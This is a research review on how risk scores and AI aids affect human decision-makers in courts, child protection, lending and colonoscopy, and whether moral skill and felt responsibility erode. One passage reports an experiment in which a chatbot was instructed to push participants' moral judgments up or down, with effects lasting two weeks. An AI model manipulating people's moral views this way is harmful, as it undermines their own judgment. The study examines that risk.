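In the bail cases, the score made decisions depend more strongly on perceived risk. It lowered the chance of jail by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 percent and raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60 percent. The effect changes direction at a perceived risk of about 42 percent, calculated from the coefficients. Overall, participants jailed slightly fewer defendants with the score (42.1 percent) than without it (44.5 percent).

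To see what this might mean for policy, Green and Chen applied their models to about 4,400 other defendants and 4,200 other borrowers. They compared the full effect of the score with its effect if it had changed only people's estimates of risk. In the loan cases, better estimates alone would have reduced rejections from 22.2 to 14.9 percent. When the simulation also included the change in how people decided, rejections rose to 23.2 percent, which wiped out the benefit. In the bail cases, the change in how people decided reduced jailing by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, so the gap between them grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Green and Chen emphasise the wider gap, but fewer defendants of both races were jailed, so it's not obvious that the result is worse overall.

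The participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Those who had used the score expressed somewhat less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not, and the two groups gave similar answers about how much priority risk should have. An agency would probably learn very little by just asking its staff whether a score had changed their priorities.

### Did the participants' priorities really change?

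In the model of the loan decisions, the score doubles the odds of rejection even for an applicant with no perceived risk. Giving risk more weight would not by itself explain this, because there would be no risk to weigh. Participants may have come to care less about the good a loan does, though Green and Chen find this unlikely. Alternatively, the measure of perceived risk may be wrong.

The risk estimates may not reflect how the decision makers saw the risk, because they came from different people. Unlike the decision makers, the participants who estimated risks could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy, which gave them a reason to copy the computer's figure. They were also poor at using the scale without help. Their average estimate was 38.5 percent, when only about 15 percent of these borrowers had actually defaulted. They may have learned from the score that 20 percent is a normal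 figure for a loan, without the score making them or anyone else much less worried about lending. If so, the decision makers' sense of the risk might hardly have changed, and nor would their decisions.

Green and Chen reply that almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell were rejected more often with the score, and that it is implausible that the same score lowered one group's risk estimates and raised the other's. This reply is not very strong, because each applicant received only about 40 decisions with the score and 40 without it, so a rejection rate could easily move several points by chance. If the decision makers' overall worry had stayed the same, one would expect roughly half of the rates to go up. The decision makers did use the score to some extent, since rejections tended to fall most for the applicants whose perceived risk fell most. But they could have used it to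 rank applicants by risk while ignoring the general message that most borrowers repay.

The bail result has a different weakness. People who all see the same score probably agree more closely about the risk. The group's average estimate is then closer to what each person believes, so decisions will follow it more closely even if nobody's priorities have changed. Green and Chen found that the score did not make participants more confident, but participants could agree more closely without being more confident.

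The experiment therefore gives good evidence that better predictions do not automatically lead to the decisions one would expect. This matters to a government buying a risk score to lend more or jail fewer people. The evidence that participants came to value safety more is weaker. The participants were also lay people who spent about 19 minutes on decisions that had no consequences for anyone. Green and Chen acknowledge that professionals may behave differently, but cite research in which judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as everyone else.

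### Child-protection workers

The clearest sign of a shift among professionals comes from the call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose overrides of faulty scores were discussed earlier. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared about 12,700 reports from before the county introduced its screening tool with about 10,900 from afterwards, leaving out reports that the law required workers to investigate. In cases that the tool rated as having the highest risk of removal, the share that workers investigated rose from 65 to 77 percent. In all other cases it fell from 61 to 49 percent.

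The workers' priorities may not have changed, even though the office's decisions moved toward the objective. The county's records hold hundreds of pieces of information about each family, and the tool may have alerted workers to dangers that they would have acted on anyway. Consistent with this, the county went on to offer services to 17 percent of the families it investigated, up from 14 percent. If workers had merely been chasing high scores, one might have expected more wasted visits. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention Green and Chen's result as another possible explanation, but their data cannot show which is right because nobody recorded how risky the workers thought each case was.

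Some workers may also have investigated cases just to avoid asking for a supervisor's approval, which they needed to drop a case if the predicted risk of removal was in the top three of twenty bands. This can't be the whole explanation, because workers investigated these cases about as often when the technical fault hid the warning as when they saw it. They may have investigated too often in the 41 cases where the warning appeared by mistake, but 41 cases are too few to be sure.

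The workers still thought for themselves. When the fault made a score too low, they investigated more often than in correctly scored cases with the same true score, and the county more often found that the family needed services. The errors were not random, so these cases may have been more serious in ways that anyone reading the file could see. But that explanation also means workers were still reading the file, as many had learned to do before the tool arrived.

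Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, mostly disputed the machine-generated risk scores they saw. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports. Some teams had access to a score from 1 to 20, which they looked up only after discussing the report and reaching a view.

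When the score matched the workers' own judgment, they said so and moved on. They found scores in the middle of the range useless, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When the score didn't match their judgment, they usually explained why they thought it was wrong. They complained that it relied too much on the family's past, gave too much weight to factors such as a parent's drinking, and left out the current report and any help the family was already getting. One team dropped a case with a score of 19 after a worker pointed out that the child was eating, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

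Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to drop an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a worker urged the others to take seriously that they couldn't rule out abuse. In the other, a team had left an allegation of sexual abuse to colleagues who already had an open case on the child. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted those colleagues to make sure someone spoke to the family. Both teams responded to the high score by reconsidering the allegation, which seems a sensible use of the score.

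These transcripts are some of the best evidence on how professionals reason with a score, because they record the reasoning as it happened. They also suggest that the workers' independence was partly stubbornness. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that agreed with its decision, even though such a score was based just as heavily on the family's past. Some objections were guesses about a model the workers had little training in.

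The statistical evidence from Douglas County is weaker than the transcripts. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between scores and decisions, but they had so few reports that their estimate is compatible with a ten-point increase in the score raising the odds of an investigation by about 80 percent or lowering them by more than half. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. A larger trial in the same county, which Eiermann and colleagues cite, seems to show a small shift toward caution. Workers with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to drop low-risk ones.

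The randomised trial that Grimon and Mills ran in another Colorado county is a better test of whether workers follow the score. At each score, teams with and without access to the tool investigated at almost the same rate. If seeing the score had led workers to give more weight to the risk of removal, the rate would have risen more steeply with the score among teams with access. An earlier draft reported that access made workers slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring families, but Grimon and Mills withdrew this after finding that it came from including 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool.

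The workers wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available, and their choices improved, so the flat line does not show that they ignored it. Children they decided not to investigate later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds that often point to abuse or neglect. A new investigation may also have added little for many of the highest-scoring children, because many already had open cases and 30 percent of those with the top score had been investigated in the previous year.

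When the score was available, teams were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their meeting notes, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills take this to mean that the score freed workers from searching old records and let them concentrate on what it left out. If so, the score had the opposite effect to value capture, because a simple number led people to think harder about other considerations. But the evidence for this is fairly thin. The list of time words includes "history", "past" and "previous", and the score summarises the family's past, so some of the increase may just reflect workers discussing what the score covers.

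### Judges

Judges might resist a score more than social workers do, since judges have higher status and more independence. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial with a judge who decided on bail in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge a printout of risk scores and a recommendation if the case number was even, and nothing if it was odd. In preliminary data from 1,891 cases, the judge released defendants on a signed promise to return, without payment, about as often with the printout (705 of 948 cases) as without it (705 of 943).

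The overall effect was therefore close to zero. There were hints that the printout made the judge stricter with men it rated as risky and more lenient with women at every level of risk. The result for men resembles the steeper line in Green and Chen's bail experiment, but the result for women does not, because a judge who simply cared more about risk would not become more lenient with high-risk women. Imai and colleagues call these findings suggestive, and with so many possible subgroups, they don't support strong conclusions. The same judge also handled both sets of cases, so the comparison would not show any general change in the judge's outlook.

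Only two of the 15 Pennsylvania judges interviewed for *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) regularly consulted the sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. One judge did not believe that their county used such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview to check. About half worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, but this was usually a secondary reason for not using the tool. Mostly, they thought it was useless or did not know where to find its output.

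This is a weak test of whether a score changes priorities, because the judges never saw a precise number that they could give too much weight to. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had reduced the output to a small box with the words "Additional Information", which advised judges to seek more information about both low-risk and high-risk defendants. The sample was also small, because only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached took part.

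Judges elsewhere have followed scores selectively. Pruss describes research from Virginia, where youth counts toward a higher risk score because young people reoffend more often. If judges had followed the score, they would have given young defendants longer sentences. They consistently departed from it, and may well have done so because they, like many people, regarded youth as a reason for mercy. The Virginia judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. In Kentucky, judges rejected recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Overriding a score can therefore reflect either prejudice or a value that the score's objective leaves out.

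### What happened when sentencing guidelines became optional?

Federal sentencing in the United States is a rough test of whether working under fixed rules changes what judges care about. From 1987, federal guidelines set a sentencing range based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record, and judges mostly had to stay within it. In 2005, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. If the guidelines had shaped judges' own sense of a fair sentence, judges who had worked under them while they were binding should have stayed closer to them than judges appointed after the ruling.

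The legal scholar Crystal Yang found some sign of this in a 2014 study of almost 400,000 defendants. Judges appointed after the ruling seemed less attached to the guidelines than judges who had worked under the mandatory system, though the earlier judges could still depart from them. Yang also found that differences in severity between judges had doubled since the ruling, partly because judges used their new freedom.

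It's hard to tell why the experienced judges stayed closer to the guidelines. They may have absorbed the guidelines' priorities, which would resemble value capture, or they may have acted out of habit or decided after years of practice that the ranges were mostly fair. Judges appointed after 2005 also differ from earlier ones in age and background. All federal judges must still calculate the guideline range before sentencing, so the comparison can't show whether an aid's influence lasts once the aid is gone. Guidelines are also rules about how much to punish, whereas most decision aids only predict what someone will do.

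The Pennsylvania judges ignored the risk tool, but nearly all of them, including some who disliked having their discretion limited, told Pruss that they followed the state's sentencing guidelines. Someone who wants to be "a judge, not a robot", as one put it, can still let a formula guide them when it is an established part of the job.

### When does the shift appear?

The Colorado teams had more information besides the score than Green and Chen's participants did. The participants had a profile with seven facts about a stranger, while the teams had the caller's account, the family's records and several colleagues who might disagree. A score probably has more influence when it is one of eight pieces of information than when it comes after ten minutes of discussion about a particular child.

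It may also matter whether people judge before or after they see the score. In Douglas County, workers had to commit to a judgment before they saw the score, and they then defended it. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, participants saw the score along with the profile. Asking people to judge first seems likely to protect their priorities, but it also makes them slower to accept a correction when the score is right. An officer who receives an estimate of civilian deaths together with a proposed target may be more like the loan participants than the Douglas County workers.

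Rules and consequences probably matter at least as much. Decisions changed most in Allegheny County, where workers needed permission to ignore the highest scores. The tool had no visible effect in Pennsylvania's courts, which could ignore it without consequence. Even in Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score". Operators in that position may follow a score they privately think is irrelevant, so their decisions could change while their priorities stayed the same.

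These comparisons involve only a handful of places, which differ in many ways at once, so they are more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them. A more basic problem is that the field studies record what professionals decided but not how risky they thought each case was. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, rejections hardly changed, so a field study of the same people would have reported that the score had no effect. The change in priorities could be inferred only because other participants had estimated the risks. Some of the professionals who seemed to resist a score may therefore have been influenced by it in ways that cancelled out. An agency could check this fairly cheaply by asking a random sample of its workers to estimate the risk in cases that their colleagues are deciding, with and without the score.

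## Do the effects last once the aid is gone?

Nearly all of these studies observed people while a score was available. Green and Chen, for instance, never asked participants who had got used to the score to work without it. If a score influences people only while they can see it, it may still lead to bad decisions, but it hasn't deskilled them. Very few researchers have tested people's moral judgement after taking an AI system away. More have tested technical skills this way, such as finding growths in the bowel, and their results conflict.

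### Moral opinions after a conversation with an AI

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot tried to change the participant's mind. If the rating was above 5, it argued that the act was less bad, and if the rating was below 5, it argued that the act was worse. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In the other four rounds, a control chatbot talked about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated the act again right after each conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time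 about two weeks later.

When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 straight away and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings in the control rounds stayed at about 5.4.

There is little reason to think that the effect grew over the two weeks after the conversation, although Teng and colleagues conclude that it did. The ratings at two weeks did not differ significantly from those straight after the conversation. Teng and colleagues report the changes as Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Their figures are 0.74 for leniency and 1.58 for strictness straight after the conversation, and 1.04 and 2.27 two weeks later (the abstract gives the last figure as 2.07). Dividing the changes by the average spread of the ratings before and after, as is usual, gives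 a *d* of about 0.5 for leniency and 0.95 for strictness at both times.

Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. According to the abstract, the effects did not extend to punishment, but the detailed results are mixed. A small shift straight after the conversation (*d* = 0.31) had disappeared two weeks later, but by then participants wanted more punishment for the acts the chatbot had called worse. The chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality, and this inconsistent pattern is weak evidence that views about punishment changed.

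The average change in the control rounds could hide a drift that looks like persuasion. When people answer a question twice, high ratings tend to fall and low ratings tend to rise, because an extreme first answer is partly chance. The chatbot always pushed ratings in those same directions, except for ratings of exactly 5. In the control rounds, the falls and rises would cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled out drift as the explanation. Drift should be small after five minutes, when people remember their first answer, and larger after two weeks, so it matters most for the claim that the change lasted. Participants also rated the same eight acts every time, so someone may have remembered an argument about one manager and his relative without changing her view of nepotism in general.

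A chatbot instructed to persuade is also very different from a decision aid at work. A social worker who sees a score of 17 gets no argument for caring less about intruding on a family, and the score does not depend on what she already thinks. But she may see thousands of scores built around the same objective, whereas the participants had twenty minutes of persuasion in total, so the effect of a decision aid could be smaller or larger. Moreover, changing one's mind after hearing an argument is not a loss of skill and may even exercise it. The experiment is decent evidence that an AI system can shift moral opinions for at least two weeks, but it provides almost no evidence about whether people became worse at judging.

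Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared the influence of an AI with that of a human majority. They randomly assigned 165 people to four groups and gave everyone 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. The human group joined a video call with six actors, who all gave an answer that went against the usual view on 12 of the dilemmas. In the AI group, the answers came instead from a supposed AI system, which was really a set of recordings that a researcher played. In the AI-reasoning group, the recordings also included a sentence or two of philosophical justification.

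On an index where lower numbers mean more conformity, participants averaged 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The AI with reasons was about as influential as the human majority (*d* = 0.22, not significant), and both were more influential than the AI without reasons (*d* = 0.80 and 0.83, respectively). These comparisons leave out the control group, so they don't show how much the AI without reasons influenced people, if at all.

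In the human group, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from what the participant wrote on a private form at the same time, compared with 2.6 percent in the AI-reasoning group. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons changed people's minds, and suggest that the change may persist. However, they never tested anyone later. The low figure is also weak evidence that minds changed, because people have little reason to pretend to agree with a machine, and the mismatch was rarest (0.8 percent) in the AI group, which conformed least.

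Most risk scores resemble the AI that gave no reasons, which one participant dismissed as "simply a soulless machine". An aid that explains its recommendations in moral terms might have more influence, but it is unknown whether that influence would last after the aid is removed.

### Finding polyps without the software

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on randomly chosen days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn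 into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The fall is unlikely to be chance (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points), and it remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, and other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against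 concluding that AI alone caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients among the possible causes.

A secondary result in the study makes these explanations more plausible. After the software arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4 percent, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Perhaps the doctors lost so much skill that the software made up for only half of the loss. It seems at least as likely that the patients or the workload had changed in a way that affected every examination. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

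Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to testing for a lasting loss. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows their results beside the Polish ones. The Norwegian study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rather than an adenoma, so only the changes are comparable between the countries.

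| | Before the software | Software on | Software off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (still using it on other days) |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal) |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started.

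This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish finding. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still allows a fall from 28.3 to roughly 23 percent, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The software had not helped them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and what they learned in that time could hide a loss of skill. The study also had no comparison group that worked without the software throughout.

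Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss of performance might therefore be real but temporary. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. If so, the Polish doctors still had the ability to find adenomas but were no longer making a full effort, and they might recover quickly once they knew the software was not coming back.

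Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single Japanese hospital for three years in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. Detection without the software did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors found more large adenomas when the software was off, and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. This would be a medical version of the shift toward the objective, since doctors would be finding more of the growths the software marks and fewer of those that matter most. But Okumura and colleagues did not randomise patients, and an effect that appears only when the software is on is not a lasting one.

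It may also matter whether people learn with the software from the start. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies.

### The mathematics trial

A trial in a Turkish high school gives much stronger evidence about learning, because it was larger and randomised. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). Almost a thousand students had a lesson from their teacher, worked through practice problems and then took an exam on the same material without help. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbooks, some had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some had a tutoring version. This version used the correct solutions and hints that teachers had written,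 and was instructed to guide students without giving away the answer.

Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students with only their books, but 17 percent worse on the exam. Students with the tutoring version did 127 percent better in practice and about the same on the exam. Whether learning suffered depended on the design of the tool, and performance with the tool was a very poor guide to performance without it. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less.

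Later findings are also mixed, judging by work that *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites. Liu and colleagues found in 2026 that AI assistance made people less persistent and hurt their independent performance, while Kestin and colleagues found in 2025 that an AI tutor outperformed active learning in class.

In the Turkish trial, students took the exam almost immediately after the practice, so it measured how much they had learned that day rather than whether they lost an existing skill over months. The trial is most relevant to new operators, such as a nurse who learns triage from ranked lists and may look competent as long as she has them.

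### Would moral skill fade in the same way?

Research on pilots gives some reason to think the effects would last. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which calls the Polish study "contested", summarises work by Casner and colleagues, who found that pilots who rely on automation mostly keep the ability to fly by hand but get worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. Moral judgement is much more like these mental skills than like flying by hand.

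Humanising Machine Intelligence's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence* gives another reason. The Australian National University researchers behind it, whose plan was discussed in the section on Vallor's arguments, argue that moral judgement plausibly requires sensitivity to the morally relevant features of a situation, which people are unlikely to have without a good deal of experience. They also draw on the old observation that when an automated system handles the simple cases, people lose the practice that would have prepared them for the difficult cases where it fails.

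Moral skill could fade further than technical skill before anyone noticed. A clinic can calculate a doctor's adenoma detection rate every month and warn her if it drops, but no agency has a comparable figure for how often a social worker notices that a visit would needlessly humiliate a family.

There are also good reasons to doubt the comparison. People get plenty of moral practice in ordinary life, but doctors practice finding polyps only at work. Polyp software also takes over the task that the Polish doctors seemed to get worse at, whereas a risk score takes over only the estimate of risk and leaves the operator to weigh that risk against other things. The closest equivalent of the Polish result would therefore be social workers who had become worse at estimating risk but might be just as good at deciding what to do about it.

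This suggests that some parts of moral skill are more vulnerable than others. General knowledge of right and wrong seems fairly safe, because people keep using it in ordinary life. Noticing is probably more at risk. A nurse who gets out of the habit of looking around the waiting room will miss both a patient whose breathing has changed and one who is terrified. But if she has only stopped looking, she may start again soon after the ranked list is removed.

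### How little anyone has tested

In a short section of their review on moral deskilling, Žnidarič and colleagues found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature. The only empirical study they describe there is a classroom quasi-experiment with a modest effect, which may have arisen because AI displaced contact with other people and time for reflection. Their search ended in August 2025, too early to include the chatbot and conformity experiments. But they were looking for harms, so they should have found any good field study of moral deskilling published by then.

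The Australian researchers planned to fill part of this gap with laboratory experiments, writing that the technology was too powerful and too new to wait for a study that followed people over time. In one experiment, participants would make the moral decisions in a task themselves, share them with a machine or leave them entirely to it, and then get a chance to cheat on another task. MINT Lab's *Templeton World Charity Foundation*, a page about the project's US$234,000 grant, mentions a forthcoming philosophical paper by Nick Schuster but no experiments. Searches turn up no published results from the cheating experiment, although some may exist.

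Even a clear result would not have answered the main question, which is whether years of working with a machine damage a person's moral judgement. Someone who cheats an hour after using one may still know that cheating is wrong, so the experiment would have measured only her willingness to act on her judgement that day.

### The missing long study

A decisive study would have to follow operators for years. Child-protection offices would suit it because they make many similar decisions and some have yet to adopt a score. Researchers could randomly assign half the offices to start using a score now and the rest to start in two and a half years. Assigning whole offices is better than assigning individuals, since colleagues discuss cases and pick up each other's habits.

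Such a study would need far more people than the colonoscopy studies had. Suppose the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If they assigned workers individually, each group would need

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.25² ≈ 251 workers.

Testing workers before they start using the score reduces this number. If their first results correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, the researchers need only 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 times as many workers, or 128. But people in the same office tend to have similar results. With ten workers per office and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 186. If a quarter of the workers leave before the end, each group must start with about 250 people in 25 offices. The correlations and the dropout rate are guesses,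 but a study with 13 or 19 participants is clearly much too small to detect a moderate loss.

Every six months, workers in all the offices would judge a set of cases without a score. The cases should be new each time, so that nobody can repeat a remembered answer, as Teng and colleagues' participants could. The test would have four parts:

1. Workers read a file and list everything that worries them or that they would want to find out. Assessors who don't know which office a worker comes from count the important points she missed, especially those that have nothing to do with the risk of removal.
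2. Workers choose between cases in which the file states the risk outright, while the benefit of a visit and the intrusion on the family vary. Their choices show how much weight they give to each.
3. Workers estimate the risk in files that do not state it. This measures their technical skill, so the researchers can see whether technical and moral skill fade together.
4. Researchers record ordinary meetings and note which moral considerations the workers raise without prompting.

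After two years, half of the offices with the score would lose it for three months, while the others kept using it. Workers who lost the score would retake the test one week and three months after its removal. If a loss found at one week had disappeared by three months, that would suggest the workers had fallen out of the habit of making an effort, as the Polish doctors may have. A loss still present at three months would strongly support the practice argument. If workers notice as much as before but give risk more weight, the score has changed their priorities instead. New recruits need a separate analysis because they may only learn the skill after the score is removed.

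A finding of no difference would also be informative if the study was large enough to rule out a moderate loss. Two years might still be too short for a loss to show in experienced staff, and results from child protection might not apply to judges or targeting officers.

Experienced workers who have never used a score should list the important points in each file for the first part of the test. They will disagree about some cases, so the researchers should count only the points that most of the workers list. Such workers will become harder to find as more offices adopt scores, which is a reason to write and test the case files now, even if the money for the full study comes later.

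## Do operators feel less responsible for decisions made with an aid?

The Polish doctors who found fewer growths without their software may have kept their ability but made less effort. Moral judgement could suffer in the same way. A judge who has worked with a risk score for years may still be able to weigh everything that matters in a case, but no longer do so because the decision doesn't feel like hers. This explanation is the main rival to Vallor's practice argument. It is also more hopeful, since someone who still has an ability should use it again once she has a reason to. Experiments show fairly clearly that people feel less responsible when a machine leaves them no choice, and that they cheat more when they can get a machine to do it for them. It is much less clear whether this applies to professionals who use decision aids.

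### Moral disengagement and the moral buffer

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (1999) tried to explain how people with ordinary moral standards come to do terrible things. People mostly keep to their standards because they would think badly of themselves if they didn't. But this self-censure only works when it is activated, and people have many ways to avoid activating it, such as describing the act as serving a good cause, playing down their own part in it, ignoring the consequences or thinking less of the victims. Bandura calls this moral disengagement, and it leaves the person's standards unchanged.

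Of the ways people excuse harm they cause, playing down their own part is the most relevant to decision aids. They may shift responsibility to an authority, or spread it across a group until nobody feels much of it. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, participants punished others for poor work with what they believed were electric shocks. They chose stronger shocks when a group shared responsibility for the level than when each person set it alone.

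Bandura also distinguishes duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. The most useful functionaries in a cruel system take their duty very seriously but don't feel accountable for the effects of what they do. Similarly, an operator who fills in every field and never skips a step may not feel responsible for the outcome.

Bandura was writing about human authorities, who can offer to take the blame. Software can't do that, but the engineer Mary Cummings argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that it can have a similar effect. She calls an interface a "moral buffer" when it lets people distance themselves from their actions. It may put physical or emotional distance between them and the people they affect, or they may start to treat the computer as the decision-maker. Her example is APACHE, a hospital system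 that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation, but if it is nearly always right, overworked staff may start to follow it by default, and a doctor can tell herself that the computer made the decision to turn off life support.

Cummings reads Bandura as saying that people stop censuring themselves so they can do something reprehensible. A moral buffer doesn't require that motive, so it seems a better description of a tired doctor who means no harm.

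Cummings's evidence is limited. She reports that in Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, 35 percent of participants refused to give shocks to a victim in another room, compared with 70 percent when they could see the victim. The second figure comes from a version in which participants also had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate, so it reflects more than visibility. Many decision aids also don't change the distance between the operator and the people affected. A social worker who screens reports, for example, wouldn't have met the family at that stage even without an aid. The moral injury that some drone crews suffer also suggests that distance doesn't always protect people. To show that people treat computers as agents, Cummings cites interviews with 29 computing students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. This is different from blaming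 a computer for one's own decision, and the APACHE example is hypothetical.

### When an AI removes the options

*Don't blame me*, the experiment with greyed-out options, directly measured how responsible people felt. The researchers analysed the answers of 274 people recruited online, who each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone. Every flight ended in an emergency, such as strong wind or a broken camera. Participants then saw six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and had seven seconds to choose one. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available. In the first nine rounds, the action that would save the drone was always available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7, and rated the responsibility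 of the system and its developer in the same way.

Participants with one option felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash or could have foreseen or prevented it. Having two options rather than six made no significant difference. Ratings of the developer did not differ between groups. The abstract says that ratings of the AI did not change either, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options, so it is unclear whether participants shifted responsibility onto the AI or only felt less of it themselves.

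No participant could have prevented the final crash. Those with several options felt responsible because they seemed to have had a real choice, and those with one option were right to feel that they had no control. They could reject every action, but participants did so in under 2 percent of decisions, and it would not have saved the drone. The one-option group's feeling isn't moral disengagement in Bandura's sense, in which people disown responsibility they really have.

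Most decision aids, such as risk scores, also leave every option open, whereas the AI in this experiment removed options and never recommended one of several. The results are therefore more worrying for a screen with a single "approve" button than for a score or a ranked list. The experiment didn't test how a recommendation affects an operator's sense of responsibility when the operator is free to reject it.

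An earlier paper, *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), reports other results from the same experiment. After the first round, the groups hardly differed in how much autonomy they felt or how meaningful they found the task. In later rounds, participants with one option rated both lower than the other participants did. Faas and colleagues conclude that the effects grew over time, but most of the gap in autonomy had appeared by the fifth round, and a typical session lasted only 40 minutes. Participants with one option also saved more drones, so an employer who counted only crashes would have preferred that design.

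Faas and colleagues describe a case study of loan officers who mainly entered data into an AI system and told applicants its decisions. The officers began to manipulate the data to get the decisions they wanted, so they evidently still regarded the decisions as partly theirs.

### The sense of agency

Someone who says she wasn't responsible for a crash may just be avoiding blame. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* raises this problem about people who claim they were only following orders, and explains why some researchers prefer an indirect measure. When people act voluntarily, they tend to perceive the action and its result as closer together in time than they really are. Psychologists call this intentional binding and treat a shorter perceived gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something oneself.

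Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied this measure to people supervising an aircraft in a simulator. As *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the task, when an alarm warned of a conflict with another aircraft, participants chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. They then estimated the time between pressing the button and learning that the manoeuvre had worked. The researchers tested four levels of automation for these steps. The more the machine did, the longer the delay seemed to participants, which suggests that their sense of agency declined gradually. In the drone experiment, by contrast, participants felt less responsible only when a single option was left.

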